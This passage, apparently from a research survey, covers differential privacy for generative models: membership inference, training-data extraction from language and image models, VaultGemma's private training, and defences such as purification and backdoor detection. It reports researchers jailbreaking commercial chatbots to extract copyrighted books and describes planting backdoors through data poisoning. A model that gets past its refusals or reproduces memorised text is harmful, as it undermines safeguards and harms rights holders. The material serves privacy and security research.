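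Actual attacks are often much less successful than these limits allow. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a private classifier on shopping records and attacked it by comparing losses. At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the attack found 5.6% of members, while the inequality allows 13.6%. At ε = 10, it found 7.8%, while the guarantee allows nearly all. Part of the difference comes from how ε is calculated. Simply adding up the privacy losses of the training steps would have given the model with ε = 1 a value of 125 instead, without changing what it leaked. But the attack was simple, and a better one might find more members.

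### Ten records from one person

These limits apply to one record, so a guarantee for each sequence of text is much weaker for a person who wrote many. With ε = 2 and δ = 0, each sequence can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e². For someone whose writing fills ten sequences, the guarantee weakens to ε = 20, a factor of about 485 million, which gives no practical protection. The chance of a secret appearing in the output could rise from one in a billion to 49% if it is in all ten sequences.

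If δ is above zero, it also grows with the number of records. For ten records at ε = 2, it becomes about 76 million times as large, so a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ rises to about 0.8%.

User-level DP solves this problem by counting everything one person wrote as a single record. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that the original definition of DP was meant to work this way. They consider guarantees for single words or sentences mostly inadequate, since removing one sentence rarely removes a secret, except in cases like a password that appears only once. A developer could also train with ε = 0.2 per sequence, which would give everyone with up to ten sequences a guarantee of ε = 2. But this requires much more noise, and a person with 50 sequences would still have ε = 10.

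Copies weaken a guarantee in the same way. If a photograph appears 200 times in the training data and each image has ε = 2, the photograph has ε = 400. *Broken Memories* (2026) used this many copies to produce memorisation on purpose. It fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 200 images, each repeated 200 times, and 120,000 images that appeared once. The repeated images served as a known set of memorised examples. Removing duplicates before training helps if the deduplication software recognises them.

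### Secrets told by several people

User-level DP protects a person to the extent that deleting everything she wrote would protect her. That works well for a private search history but less well for conversation. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Alice tells Bob about her divorce, and Bob tells Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages leaves Bob's in the data. Treating whole conversations as part of Alice's record would also cover Bob's replies to her, but not his conversation with Charlie, because she took no part in it.

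Some people whose information is in the training data have no record of their own. Brown and colleagues found an email from the energy company Enron in which an employee gave a colleague his wife's social security number to arrange insurance. User-level DP would limit the influence of the employee's emails on the model, but this would protect his wife only because nobody else had written her number down.

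The guarantee weakens as more people write about a secret, even if the secret is no less sensitive. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for over a year before publication. If the guarantee were ε = 2 for each journalist, it would be ε = 600 for a secret that 300 of them wrote about. Removing duplicates would not help much, because the journalists' messages covered the same subject in different words.

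A guarantee for each secret, rather than each person, would meet the objection. But someone would first have to find every passage that reveals the secret, including indirect ones such as a question about who gets custody of the children, and DP is attractive because it avoids such judgements. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text intended for the public. They accept that training with DP never gives a person less privacy than the same training without it, but they object to calling the result "privacy-preserving" when the guarantee does not match what people mean by a secret.

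### What language models reproduce without DP

The value of a guarantee also depends on how much models leak without one. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They took 50-token passages at short intervals throughout each book and calculated how likely the model was to continue each passage with exactly the next 50 tokens. They counted a continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding because a model that gives each correct token a probability of about 87% only just reaches it.

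For Llama 3.1 70B, about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, passed the test, but the share varied widely between books. The model had memorised almost all of *1984*, and passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of the first *Harry Potter* book. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, the model's developer, coverage was below 0.4% in every model. Half of the 200 books in the sample were chosen at random and the other half included many popular titles, so the sample overstates how much of a typical book the models reproduce.

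Two checks support the conclusion that these passages came from the training data. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely copied quotations from a book that Llama had largely memorised. The Llama models also reproduced almost nothing from books published after their training ended. In one of these books, no passage had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵ except the copyright notice and popular quotations.

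Commercial chatbots add refusals and output filters, but these don't remove what a model has memorised. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four chatbots in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026) and measured the share of a book that appeared in long, nearly word-for-word stretches of output. For the first *Harry Potter* book, the highest shares extracted were 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The researchers needed a jailbreak only for Claude and GPT-4.1.

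These are the worst cases. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. They used different settings for each model, so we can't use the figures to rank the models by risk. All four companies have since released newer models, which the experiments did not include.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. For their main experiments, they trained 128 reference models on random halves of a dataset to measure how a model's loss on a text changes when the text is in its training data. They then used these differences to infer whether a text was in another model's training data.

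The area under the curve (AUC) measures the attack's success. It is the probability that the attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member, and guessing gives 0.5. For models trained in the usual way, with a single pass through the data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. Repeating the data clearly raised it. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much.

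A DP guarantee of ε = 2 would limit the AUC only to 0.88, which is higher than the AUC Hayes and colleagues measured without any DP. On average, then, the guarantee is weaker than the privacy these models already had. It is valuable because it protects unusual records, whose risk does not show in an average.

Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between membership inference and extraction, so a model that passes one test may fail the other. Earlier studies that reported AUCs of about 0.8 often compared training texts with newer texts, which an attacker can tell apart by their date. Hayes and colleagues avoid that mistake, but their largest model is small by current standards, and few attackers could afford to train 128 reference models for a large model.

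### What image generators reproduce without DP

*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR10. They generated about a million images, compared them with the training set, and found copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.6% of the set. An outsider without the training set could not have identified the copies this way.

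Diffusion models seem to leak less than autoregressive image models, which build a picture token by token. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, compared them using 10,000 training images and 10,000 unseen images from ImageNet. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their best attack identified 94.57% of an autoregressive model's training images, while comparable attacks on diffusion models identified 6.38%.

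An attack's success can also rule out values of ε through the DP inequality. An attack that identifies 94.57% of a model's members at this false-positive rate rules out any guarantee with ε below about 4.5, including ε = 2. The diffusion result is consistent with ε = 2, but that does not establish a guarantee for the diffusion models, because it may only mean that nobody has found a better attack.

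Kowalczuk and colleagues also recovered 698 training images from the largest autoregressive model, VAR-d30, after 5,000 generations. They recovered 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H, which contains a small diffusion model. They report that an earlier attack on a diffusion model had to generate 175 million images to find 50. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference in risk, because an autoregressive model can complete an image from its first part, and the attackers supplied that part from a real training image.

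*Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that extraction of training images from diffusion models is also correlated with duplication in the training set, and more strongly when the set is large.

### Are GAN samples private without added noise?

People sometimes argue that synthetic data are private because no synthetic record belongs to a real person. Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022), in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, proved a version of this claim for ordinary GANs. Under their assumptions, n samples from a GAN trained on m records satisfy (ε, δ)-DP with

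$$\delta=\frac{O(n/m)}{\varepsilon\,(1-e^{-\varepsilon})}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that changing one of m records shifts any average over the dataset by an amount proportional to 1/m. If the GAN closely matches its training distribution, generators trained on two datasets that differ in one record must also be close. Lin and colleagues use this closeness to bound how much one generated sample can reveal about which dataset was used. The bound grows in proportion to the number of generated samples.

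The resulting guarantee is very weak. A hospital that picked n of its m patient records at random and published them unaltered would satisfy DP with ε = 0 and δ = n/m, because each patient would have only an n/m chance of exposure. No one would call this private. The GAN's δ grows at the same rate. For 1,000 samples from a GAN trained on 100,000 records, n/m is 1%.

This is why researchers usually require δ to be far below 1/m. For 100,000 records, it should be well under 10⁻⁵. The theorem does not achieve this even for a single sample, and Lin and colleagues show that for very small ε no proof could get δ below order 1/m. Accepting a larger ε hardly helps, because reducing δ from 1% to one in a million would take an ε of about 10,000, ignoring constants.

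Even this weak guarantee holds only if the GAN has learned almost perfectly. The bound includes an error term for the gap between the trained generator and the best possible one, and the 1/m rate appears only if that term is negligible. Suppose the other constants are 1, ε is 1 and the error is 0.01. Then δ is at least 1.6% for one generated sample, however many records the GAN trained on, and after about 60 samples the guarantee no longer protects anything. One part of the error shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of training examples drawn. Getting it below 1/m for 100,000 records would take more than 10 billion draws, even with a constant of 1. No one can check the rest of the error for a real GAN.

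Lin and colleagues also bound membership inference by an attacker who can draw unlimited samples. The gap between the attacker's true- and false-positive rates is at most of order m^(−1/4), where m is the number of training records, so halving this bound takes 16 times as many records. This supports the intuition that large training sets are safer. But the bound applies to the average record, under similar assumptions, and one patient with a rare disease could be far more exposed. Lin and colleagues conclude that a meaningful guarantee needs an additional technique such as DP-SGD.

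### Prompts and retrieved documents

A privacy guarantee on training covers only the training records. Suppose a hospital trains a chatbot with DP, and a doctor asks it about a patient. If the software adds the patient's file to the prompt, the chatbot can quote the file in full. The post-processing rule doesn't apply, because the reply depends on the file as well as the model. Protecting the file requires access controls or a separate private method for generating the reply.

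Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2024), in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, stress that DP limits what people can learn from the finished model but doesn't restrict who handles the data, so the developer may see every record during training. They add that the best private models often start from large public ones, which are too big to run on a phone. Users then have to send their messages to a company's servers, where they may lose more privacy than DP training gave them. Smaller models that run on personal devices have since reduced this problem for some tasks.

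### Public pretraining data

The main objection of Tramèr and colleagues concerns models trained first on public web data and then on private data with DP. The guarantee covers only the second stage, so the model can still memorise and repeat anything from the first. A model described as private could therefore leak a person's details from the web data, which its developers didn't consider worth protecting.

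People whose data is public have not necessarily agreed to every use of it. Brown and colleagues mention someone who put his name, address and phone number on GitHub as contact information. Researchers later extracted those details from a language model. Other personal data reaches the web through leaks, or through posts meant to expose someone. A trained model can also retain text that its author has since deleted.

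The two-stage method's guarantee holds exactly for the private stage and protects people whose data would otherwise have no protection. The dispute is mostly about what the developer may claim. A hospital can accurately say that the model has ε = 2 for each patient in the second stage, but calling the whole model private is misleading. Tramèr and colleagues suggest pretraining on carefully selected sources or on data whose owners have consented, though they leave open whether this would work as well. Pretraining with DP, as Google did for VaultGemma, extends a guarantee to the web text, but only for each sequence.

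### Facts about groups

DP does not prevent property inference, which can reveal facts about a whole dataset that its owner wants to keep secret, such as the make-up of a company's customer base. In *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (2021), the attacker collects images from a GAN, labels the people in them by gender with a classifier, and uses the proportions to estimate those of the training set. If 7,000 of 10,000 training photographs show women, removing one photograph changes the share by less than 0.01 percentage points. DP limits only the effect of individual records, so a generator trained with it can still reveal the share accurately.

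Facts about groups can also harm individuals. If a privately trained model learns that a certain gene usually leads to a disease, an insurer can use this against anyone known to carry the gene. The harm would be the same for carriers who never gave their data, so no guarantee about the training records could prevent it.

### Copyright

DP offers limited protection for copyrighted text. If a passage appears in only one training sequence, a sequence-level guarantee makes the model unlikely to reproduce it, because a model trained without that sequence would almost never produce the same 50 tokens by chance. But a famous passage may appear in thousands of sequences, and the guarantee then puts almost no limit on the chance of reproducing it. Cooper and colleagues suspected that popular books would be memorised more because of this repetition, and the owners of these books often have the most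 to lose.

DP also doesn't define what counts as a copy. Cooper and colleagues describe three questions in the American lawsuits: whether training on protected works is fair use, whether the model itself is a copy, and whether its outputs are copies. A low ε can provide evidence on the second and third questions, but it doesn't legalize downloading a pirated book and training on it.

According to Ahmed and colleagues, the two American decisions issued by January 2026 found that training can be fair use, with limits, and noted that the authors who sued had not shown substantial copying in the outputs. A German court had found that both memorised text inside a model and the text it produces can infringe copyright, but the ruling was under appeal. A court that takes the German view would ask whether a particular song or book is in the model, and a privacy guarantee for each sequence does not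 settle that when the training data contains many copies of the work.

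## How much quality does differential privacy cost a generative model?

Training with differential privacy (DP) makes most models worse, and a generative model usually loses more quality than a small classifier. One reason is that DP-SGD adds noise to the gradient for every parameter, so the total noise grows with the number of parameters while the clipping limit C stays the same. VaultGemma, Google's private language model, has about 1 billion parameters, and its training added noise with a standard deviation of 0.614C to each number in the summed gradient. With batches of 1,000 records, the noise in the average gradient would be about 19C long, while the gradient itself can't be longer than C. Google used batches of about 518,000, which reduced the noise to 0.04C.

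A classifier also needs to learn less from its data than a generator does. It can tell cats from dogs by features that thousands of photographs share. People judge a generator partly on details, such as the date of a treaty or the pattern on a carpet. Many of these details occur in only a few records, and differential privacy limits what a model can learn from so few.

### Scaling laws for private language models

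A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) built one around the noise-batch ratio, which is the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient when C = 1. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614 and batch size of 518,000 give a ratio of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

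They trained versions of BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters. They used 18 noise levels and also trained without noise. From the results, they estimated the loss for any model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio in between. Privacy software can calculate the ratio for any batch size, dataset and ε, so they could search for the best way to spend a given amount of computation. They measured computation in arithmetic operations with a standard approximation,

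$$F=6\,P\,B\,S\,T,$$

where P is the number of parameters, B the number of sequences in a batch, S the number of tokens in a sequence and T the number of steps.

In one of their configurations, 100 million people each contribute one sequence of 512 tokens, and ε = 4. The best model has 330 million parameters and trains for 49,000 steps on batches of 880,000 sequences. The formula gives 6 × (3.3 × 10⁸) × (8.8 × 10⁵) × 512 × (4.9 × 10⁴), or about 4.4 × 10²² operations. The model processes 22 trillion tokens, about 67,000 per parameter. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, the same computation would train a model with 19 billion parameters, almost 60 times as many.

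The batch is so large because a larger batch lowers the ratio of noise to batch size. While the batch is a small part of the dataset, doubling it nearly halves this ratio. Eventually each record appears in so many batches that the noise has to grow almost as fast as the batch, and the ratio stops falling. With N records, this happens at a batch size of roughly N√(ε/T). Here that is 10⁸ × √(4/49,000), or about 900,000, which is close to the chosen batch size.

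The table shows the lowest loss that McKenna and colleagues predict for different amounts of data, once extra computation no longer helps much.

| Records | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 |

The model typically gives the correct hidden token a probability of about 19% at a loss of 1.66 and 6% at a loss of 2.81. Training on ten times as many records lowers the loss about as much as raising ε from 1 to 16. For anyone who can get the data, collecting more is therefore a much better way to recover quality than weakening the privacy guarantee. More computation alone is not enough, because with 100 million records and ε = 1, a model of about 114 million parameters already gets most of the available benefit.

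Training with DP still differs from ordinary training when ε is very large. At ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like it did at ε = 1 than without DP.

These predictions go well beyond the experiments. McKenna and colleagues used batches of 1,024 in all their main runs and made slightly less than one pass through their data, whereas the configuration above would use each record about 430 times. They acknowledge that their results best fit settings where each person keeps supplying new text. When they varied the actual batch size but kept the noise-batch ratio fixed, smaller batches sometimes gave a lower loss, which they could not fully explain. Still, a revised version of the law predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%, even though VaultGemma is a larger model and writes text instead of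 filling in gaps.

### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 as the largest open language model trained from scratch with DP. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles as the largest version of Gemma 2, which was trained without DP. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Short sequences take less computation, which made it feasible to train with very large batches.

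Some documents appear up to seven times in the training data, and the privacy guarantee applies to each copy as a separate record. A sequence that appears seven times therefore has a weaker guarantee of ε = 14, with δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 Google TPU chips. Random sampling produces batches of varying size, so the program padded small batches and trimmed large ones to a fixed size, and the privacy accounting allowed for this. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through the data. Under the 20-token rule, an ordinary model of this size would train on 20 billion tokens, although developers often train small models for much longer.

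The table gives some of the benchmark scores in the technical report, in percent.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

The loss is largest on TriviaQA, where VaultGemma answered fewer than a third as many questions correctly as Gemma 3. This is consistent with DP mainly removing facts that few documents mention. The small gap on SocialIQA is less informative because the questions have three options, so guessing would score about 33%.

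Sinha and McKenna (2025) conclude in Google's announcement of VaultGemma that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. That is a little generous, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was clearly better on HellaSwag. The comparison with GPT-2 also understates the quality lost to differential privacy, because VaultGemma had a newer design and far more training data. Gemma 3 is closer to VaultGemma in age and size, but it was trained on a different mixture of data, so the gap between the two is only an estimate of that loss.

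To test for memorisation, Google gave the model 50 tokens from each of about 1 million training samples and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens. A continuation counted as memorised if it matched exactly or differed by no more than 10% in edit distance. Google found no memorised samples for VaultGemma but some for every ordinary Gemma model. If the samples were random, this result would put VaultGemma's true rate below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence. The test could still miss text that the model would reproduce once in a thousand tries, which Cooper and colleagues counted as extraction in their study of books.

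No language model larger than VaultGemma seems to have been trained from scratch with DP since. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (January 2026) credits VaultGemma's developers with training the first 1-billion-parameter model this way, and *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (May 2026) still uses VaultGemma as its example of a private language model.

### False statements

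Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that when private models fail to learn a fact, they often generate something made up instead of omitting it.

They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about AI and 231 about science that did not exist when GPT-J was trained. They then gave the model the title of each new article and asked it to write the text. An automated method called FactScore split the result into single claims and checked each one against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that the article supported.

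| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Private fine-tuning scored 2.5 to 6.1 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning, which is a small gap in absolute terms but large relative to the 4 to 5 points that ordinary fine-tuning added. On the AI articles, ordinary fine-tuning added 4.8 points, while private fine-tuning added 0.9 at ε = 16 and left the model slightly below its starting point at ε = 8, though that drop may be chance. Most of the differences between private and ordinary fine-tuning were statistically significant, but the one at ε = 16 on the AI articles was not when the researchers compared topics instead of individual replies.

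Five computer science students also rated claims from 30 AI articles without relying on FactScore. In the half where both models had scored well, the students judged 51% of the ordinary model's claims correct, compared with 43% of the private model's at ε = 16. The source article supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. In the low-scoring half, the two models were about equally inaccurate, but the private model made more unsupported claims. The students often disagreed with the automated checker about whether the source supported a claim, so the exact FactScores are less reliable than the direction of the results.

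VaultGemma showed a larger gap. On the science articles, 39.5% of its claims were supported, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 50.3% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it was released before any of these articles existed. On the AI articles, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, well above GPT-2's 27.7% but below Gemma 3's 51.9%.

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise spreads a model's probability over more words, including wrong ones. They show this with a simple model that counts which word follows which and adds Laplace noise to every count. Suppose a person appears in the training data three times, always with the same food out of 25 possible foods. At ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 3. Once the program replaces negative counts with zero, each of the 24 wrong foods has an average count of 1.5, or 36 in total, while the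 right food has about 3.6. The probability of the right food therefore falls from 100% to about 9%. The fine-tuned versions of GPT-J also spread their probability over more words as ε fell, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without DP, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, it learned only facts that appeared 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, it didn't learn even those. The definition of DP would allow a model to learn something that appears in 60 records, so here the noise removed more than the guarantee required. But the experiment used only five facts at each of six frequencies, or about 580 sentences per pass. McKenna and colleagues' results suggest that the same ε would do much less damage with a larger dataset,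 so these thresholds probably don't apply to VaultGemma.

In the main fine-tuning experiment, the private and ordinary runs differed in batch size, number of passes and the scaling of their updates as well as in noise, so the noise may not explain the whole difference in results. The paper also describes its privacy unit as a 512-token sequence in one place and a whole document in another, so the guarantee for long articles is unclear. The researchers did not try training the models to say when they are unsure, which might replace some false statements with acknowledged gaps.

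### Images

The starting point matters far more for images than in these text experiments. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) compares published results on CIFAR10 and on 64×64-pixel CelebA faces. The table lists Dockhorn and colleagues' diffusion model, which learned only from private images, separately from methods that used public ones. DP-Diffusion is the method from *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images*, and DP-LDM works on an autoencoder's compressed codes.

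| Starting point | Method | ε | CIFAR10 FID | CelebA FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Dockhorn and colleagues | 10 | 97.7 | 78.3 |
| Public model, fine-tuned privately | DP-Diffusion | 10 | 9.8 | – |
| Public model, fine-tuned privately | DP-LDM | 10 | 8.4 | 14.3 |
| Existing generator, steered by private votes | Private Evolution | 0.67 | 7.87 | – |

Without DP, Briglia and colleagues' ordinary diffusion model scored 7.2 on CIFAR10, and Wang and colleagues' best scores were between 3 and 4. The methods that use public images come fairly close to these scores, but the model trained from scratch does not. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. *DP-SAPF* (2026), which fine-tunes versions of Stable Diffusion with DP, points out that some earlier work shrank face and medical images to 32 by 32 pixels, which makes the task easier.

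Images with a worse FID are not always less useful. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026) tested its method, FETA-Pro, on four image collections with ε = 10 and with no noise. The noise raised FID from 1.1 to 2.5, from 5.7 to 11.6, from 7.0 to 20.0 and from 6.6 to 20.3. But classifiers trained on the synthetic images lost at most 2.9 percentage points of accuracy, and only 0.1 on one collection. A classifier can learn from pictures with slightly wrong textures as long as each class remains recognisable. The paper also compares two methods that use public images, both at ε = 1. The method with the worse FID on all four collections produced the more accurate classifier on three.

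Another way to keep quality is to accept a weaker guarantee that protects only chosen attributes of each record. In *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025), a standard private model trained on 3 million bedroom photographs at ε = 0.5 produced pictures with badly distorted colours. A model with the weaker guarantee had an FID of 42.4, compared with 26.5 without DP. It started from blurred versions of the photographs, which the experiment treated as public. This would suit an owner who cares only about protecting the fine detail in the photographs, but not one who needs to hide whether a photograph was in the data at all.

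### Tables and rare groups

Small groups lose the most accuracy in private tables, as they do in private k-means. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its 10,000 patients have each disease, with Laplace noise at ε = 1. The noise typically changes a count by about 1.4, which is an error of less than 0.1% for a disease with 2,000 patients but 28% for one with five.

Combining columns makes the problem worse. Twenty yes-or-no columns have about 1 million possible combinations, most of which describe nobody. If the hospital adds noise to every combination and replaces negative counts with zero, the empty combinations gain an average of half a patient each. The published table would contain about half a million invented patients and 10,000 real ones. Developers usually avoid this by measuring a few columns at a time and generating rows that fit those counts. This preserves common relationships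 but can lose a pattern that appears only when five columns are combined, such as a drug reaction in older women with two other conditions.

In neural networks, clipping adds to the loss of quality. A model usually has larger gradients on records it predicts badly, and these records often come from small groups. Suppose 1% of the records belong to such a group and have gradients of length 10, while the rest have gradients of length 1. In ordinary training, the group supplies about 9% of the total gradient length, which helps the model improve on its records. If DP-SGD clips every gradient to length 1, that share falls to 1%. The added noise then makes the weaker signal harder to learn from.

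Ramesh and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such unequal losses in statistical estimates, classifiers and language models. With a generator, these losses can also affect people who never gave their data. If a synthetic patient table leaves out a rare disease, any diagnostic tool trained on it will miss that disease in future patients. A developer can collect more data from a small group, but lowering the noise for that group alone would weaken its privacy protection, and people with unusual records need that protection most.

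### How much public pretraining helps

Many researchers argue that private training rarely has to start from scratch. A model can learn grammar, or what faces look like, from public data and use its privacy budget only to learn what is specific to the private data.

At ε = 10 on CIFAR10, starting from a public model cut FID from 97.7 to below 10. But CIFAR10 consists of everyday animals and vehicles, much like the public ImageNet photographs often used for pretraining. The benefit should be smaller for private images unlike any public ones, such as unusual medical scans, and Private Evolution does perform much worse on these.

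For text, the effect depends on whether the information comes from pretraining or fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues also tested GPT-J on 250 Wikipedia articles from its public training data. Its FactScore was 30.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, 29.5% at ε = 16 and 30.6% at ε = 8, so private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage its knowledge from pretraining. The earlier results showed that facts found only in the new articles were much harder to add. In the experiment with invented facts, the pretrained GPT-2 learned some at ε = 30, while a randomly initialised version learned none. At ε = 13 and below, neither version learned any.

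Public pretraining is therefore likely to help a hospital more if it wants a model to write in the style of its discharge letters than if it wants the model to learn about a treatment only its own doctors use.

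## Which defences without a formal guarantee transfer, and which fail?

Many defences for classifiers have no proof, and people use them because they stopped attacks in tests. Mohus and Li (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, reviewed how such defences had performed on models trained without labels. They finished searching in August 2022 and narrowed 9,129 papers to 86. Differential privacy (DP) made up 72% of the defences for GANs and 33% of those for autoencoders. These shares measure how often papers covered a defence, not how well it worked. Apart from DP, Mohus and Li found few effective defences, and many papers described an attack without offering a defence.

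### Defences that depend on classes

Mohus and Li judged that defensive distillation applies only to classification. In this method, a developer trains one classifier, then a second that learns to reproduce the first one's class probabilities. During training, a temperature setting softens the probabilities. At a temperature of 20, for example, scores of 4 and 0 for two classes give 55% and 45% instead of 98% and 2%. To match the softened probabilities, the second classifier learns scores that are very far apart. When the developer turns the temperature back down, small changes to the input barely affect the loss, so the gradient gives an attacker little guidance on how to change the input.

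Defensive distillation trains a classifier to reproduce another classifier's class probabilities, which an autoencoder doesn't have. A developer could try it on a language model's next-token probabilities, but hiding the gradient would not stop attacks such as PAIR, which don't use it. There is also little reason to adapt defensive distillation, because Carlini and Wagner broke it on classifiers in 2017.

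Fine-pruning and activation clustering defend against backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants by poisoning the training data. For example, a backdoored classifier might label any road sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. Fine-pruning removes neurons that contribute little on clean data, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Activation clustering takes all the training examples with one label and groups them by the network's internal activations. The poisoned examples tend to form their own group because the network classifies them by the sticker.

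Neither fine-pruning nor activation clustering worked on generative models. According to Mohus and Li, fine-pruning left the planted behaviour in place and made the generated samples worse, while activation clustering struggled to tell clean data from malicious data. One plausible reason is that a generator uses many of the same neurons for the attacker's output as for its ordinary output. Activation clustering also starts by sorting examples by label, which it can't do when there are no labels. These results come from only two of the 86 papers, so they don't rule out versions redesigned for generators.

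### Dropout and weight normalisation

A classifier's owner can make membership inference harder by reporting only the most likely classes or by rounding their probabilities. In *LOGAN*, Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2019) point out that these defences don't suit generative models, which don't output class probabilities. They instead tested two training techniques on GANs that generate faces. The first, dropout, switched off a random half of the discriminator's connections at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual images. The second, weight normalisation, stored the length and direction of each neuron's weights separately so that training could adjust them independently.

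The attacker in this test had a copy of the discriminator, which tends to rate training images as more realistic than new ones. The attacker ranked a set of face images by that rating and guessed that the highest-rated ones were in the training set. The table shows the attacker's improvement over random guessing, in percent, for GANs trained on the 10 or 500 people with the most images in a face dataset.

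| Defence | 10 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 52 |
| Weight normalisation | 88 | 46 |
| Dropout | 70 | 23 |

Dropout clearly weakened the attack, but the GAN needed more training to produce plausible faces. Weight normalisation hardly helped, and it often made training unstable because one of the two networks far outperformed the other. With differential privacy at ε = 1.5, the attack did no better than guessing, but the images were very bad at every ε below 10. At ε = 28.3, the attack was up to 85% accurate.

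Withholding the discriminator also helps, and it doesn't reduce image quality because generating images doesn't require the discriminator. On a random tenth of the face collection, the attack was 100% accurate with the discriminator and 40% accurate with only generated images, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 60% if the attacker already knew some of the training images.

Mohus and Li found no work on homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data, and suggested researching it. The method could hide the records from whoever runs the training, but as Hayes and colleagues note, it leaves the final parameters unchanged, so attacks on the finished model work as well as before.

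### Purifying the input

Mohus and Li also listed defences that looked usable without labels but still needed testing. One was MagNet, which puts autoencoders trained to reconstruct normal images in front of a classifier. It rejects inputs that the autoencoders reconstruct badly and gives the classifier reconstructions of the rest. Neither step needs labels, but no one seems to have since tested MagNet on an unsupervised model. Carlini and Wagner bypassed it on classifiers in 2017.

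Later researchers pursued a similar idea with diffusion models. DiffPure, a well-known version, adds random noise to the input and then removes it with a diffusion model. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would largely drown out an attack that changed each colour value by 0.03. The noise must be strong enough to do this without destroying real detail. This method, called adversarial purification, doesn't require retraining the model that receives the cleaned image. A developer could therefore put it in front of an encoder or a vision-language model, although most of the evidence comes from classifiers.

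Early tests made diffusion purification look stronger than it was. A proper attack needs the gradient through every denoising step, which takes a lot of computation, and each run uses different noise. One shortcut, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), computes the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this is nearly right for blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change a clean image, but sends the attack in the wrong direction for diffusion purifiers, which noticeably change even clean images.

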